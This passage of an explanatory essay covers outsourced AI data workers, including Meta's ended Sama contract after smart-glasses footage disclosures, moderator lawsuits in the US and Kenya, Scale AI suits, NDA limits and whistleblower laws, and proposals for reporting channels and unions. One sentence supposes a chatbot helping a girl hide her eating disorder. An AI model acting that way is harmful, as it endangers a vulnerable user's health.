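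The workers who labelled the smart-glasses footage were training Meta's AI to interpret images and also checked its answers to users, according to MyJoyOnline. In February 2026 they told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people having sex and using the toilet. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Sama's contracts typically included NDAs that discouraged such disclosures. On 31 March Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed that it was investigating, according to HapaKenya (2026). The workers had therefore revealed a possible problem with how Meta obtained its training data, which nobody could have found by checking the labels for accuracy.

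Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims* reports that a Kenyan workers' organisation blamed the disclosures. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards, which Sama disputes. The timing fits retaliation but doesn't prove it. Whatever Meta's reason, other workers may conclude that speaking out can lead to all their colleagues losing their jobs, which is a stronger deterrent than any clause in an NDA.

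### What came out in court

The first large case concerned content moderation, not AI training. Selena Scola, who moderated for Facebook in California through a contractor, sued in 2018 over psychological trauma. Her complaint left out details of what she had seen because she feared Facebook would use her NDA against her. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of about $4,600 before legal fees. Each would get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosed condition could get more. Facebook also promised better access to counselling but admitted no wrongdoing. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the work had made anyone ill.

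The main Kenyan cases also concern moderation. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and poor mental health support. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that a month later, lawyers for both companies asked the court to stop him from speaking, arguing that his interviews could prejudice the case. In March 2023, after Meta had closed the Nairobi moderation centre, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

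Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in the country and did not employ the moderators. It lost that argument on appeal in September 2024, after mediation had failed. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that moderators said they earned 60,000 shillings a month, which matches the pay in the Sama contracts in Tighanimine and colleagues' audit. Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices.

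The court has since combined the two cases, which now involve 187 moderators as well as Motaung. In April 2026 it ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination on her sworn statement, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her claims that Meta had no part in hiring or firing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Her answers could show how closely a client can watch people it doesn't formally employ. But the ruling was procedural, and the court had yet to set a hearing date. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

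The August 2026 case covers both moderation and AI training, including work on the smart-glasses footage. MAE says that when he protested about the sexual material he had to label, the company responded by giving him an NDA to sign. The workers also filed schedules that appear to show a shift growing from seven hours to eight hours and 26 minutes while the break shrank from 46 minutes to 30. The schedules are more informative than a worker's memory, but the court has not tested them yet.

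In the United States, two groups of cases concern AI training. Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued in December 2024, arguing that the company had misclassified its workers as independent contractors, denying them rights such as the minimum wage. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that Scale agreed to settle without admitting liability and that a court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who worked in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that another former worker filed a wage suit in May 2025, on the day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale.

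*Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed in January 2025, comes closest to the situation of red-teamers. *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that the workers allege Scale and two related firms didn't properly disclose how disturbing the job would be. Some say they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. The National Law Review reports that the workers claim moral injury as well as depression, anxiety and PTSD. The case was still before a federal court in 2025. A ruling on the moral injury claim could clarify what employers owe people who have to write such material, but a settlement would leave that question open, as it did in Scola's case.

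### Who may speak despite an NDA

An NDA can't override every legal right. American labour law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another, whatever their contracts say, but it doesn't protect independent contractors. A rater employed by GlobalLogic has this right, while an Outlier freelancer has it only if the authorities decide that the freelancer is legally an employee. A 2016 federal law gives both employees and contractors immunity from trade-secret claims if they tell an official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected breach of the law.

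Newer rules deal with AI more directly, but they differ in whom they cover:

| Rule | Contractors and vendor staff | Protected reports |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not covered | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself |
| EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 | Covered, including freelancers and suppliers' staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as data protection and product safety |
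| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Would cover independent contractors, and probably vendor staff through their own employer | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and failures to deal with serious public dangers |

SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although earlier drafts included contractors. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law may protect an employee who tests whether a model helps to build biological weapons, but not a contractor who finds that a chatbot helps a girl hide her eating disorder. Even an employee's report about that chatbot would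 probably fall short of the threshold.

The European directive is the best fit for outsourced work. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. An Italian freelancer who reported that a platform was collecting private footage illegally would not be breaching the NDA if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal the violation. But the directive does not normally cover complaints about long shifts. It also does not protect workers who go straight to the press, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem properly. It is doubtful whether the directive would help a Kenyan working for a Kenyan supplier.

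The American bill would protect more kinds of reports than SB 53, but it would probably still not cover a rater's complaint that a guideline mislabels jokes about immigrants. Most bad guidelines break no law and endanger nobody, so it is reasonable for a whistleblower law to exclude complaints about them, but developers need another way to hear about them.

### Contracts with exceptions

The cheapest remedy is a narrower NDA. It could list what is secret, such as unfixed faults, dangerous instructions, users' identities and test answers, and specify when each duty of secrecy ends. It could also explicitly allow workers to describe the job to a doctor or therapist, discuss conditions with colleagues and a union, and report problems to a regulator. A red-teamer can tell a therapist about playing a groomer without revealing the prompt that worked. Developers could require these terms in their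 contracts with vendors, where Anthropic already sets standards for workers' wellness.

If access to care lets more people stay, the developer keeps the judgments of raters who find the material upsetting and may see harms that others miss. The exception for colleagues would also help if it let raters discuss the guidelines, since they could find out whether a rule confuses everyone or only one of them. They should do this after labelling, because they may start to copy one another if they talk beforehand. But no exception stops a vendor from quietly declining to renew a worker's contract.

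### A channel past the vendor

A direct channel to the developer would prevent complaints from getting lost on the way. A Google rater hired through a staffing firm has two companies between them and Google. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 raters notice a guideline is wrong and each has a one in ten chance of telling a supervisor. If the staffing firm and the outsourcing firm above it each pass on a quarter of the complaints they receive, there is about a 78 per cent chance that the developer never hears of the problem. If the raters can write to the developer directly and are no more willing to complain, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent.

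This has some precedent. The 2020 settlement required Facebook's vendors to tell moderators how to report breaches of Facebook's workplace standards. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but only for employees the law covers. The European directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a channel for their own staff, but lets them decide whether to open it to suppliers' staff.

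The channel should accept a random code instead of a name, so a rater can receive a reply without being identified. It also needs a rule that a complaint about a guideline won't count against the vendor. Otherwise a vendor that fears losing the contract, as Sama did, has a reason to discourage its raters from using the channel.

### Unions and worker associations

An association can report a problem without revealing which member noticed it. In May 2023, more than 150 people whose work supported Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union for content moderators. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which represents people who train AI, campaigns for better pay and mental health services and against "draconian" NDAs. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements,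 according to *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya). American independent contractors have no comparable federal right to bargain.

The developer benefits mainly because an association can compare reports from several vendors. If raters at three companies all say that a rule marks harmless slang as hateful, the rule is probably flawed, but a vendor that sees only its own raters' reports might blame the raters. An association could also hold the list that connects raters' names to their codes, since it has less reason than a vendor to give that list to a client.

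However, associations may put a pay claim ahead of a badly worded guideline, and their members may have different views from raters who don't join. A complaint from a project with only three raters is easy to trace, even if the association signs it. To judge whether a guideline is wrong, an association has to see it, so an NDA's exception for unions would have to cover guidelines as well as pay and hours.
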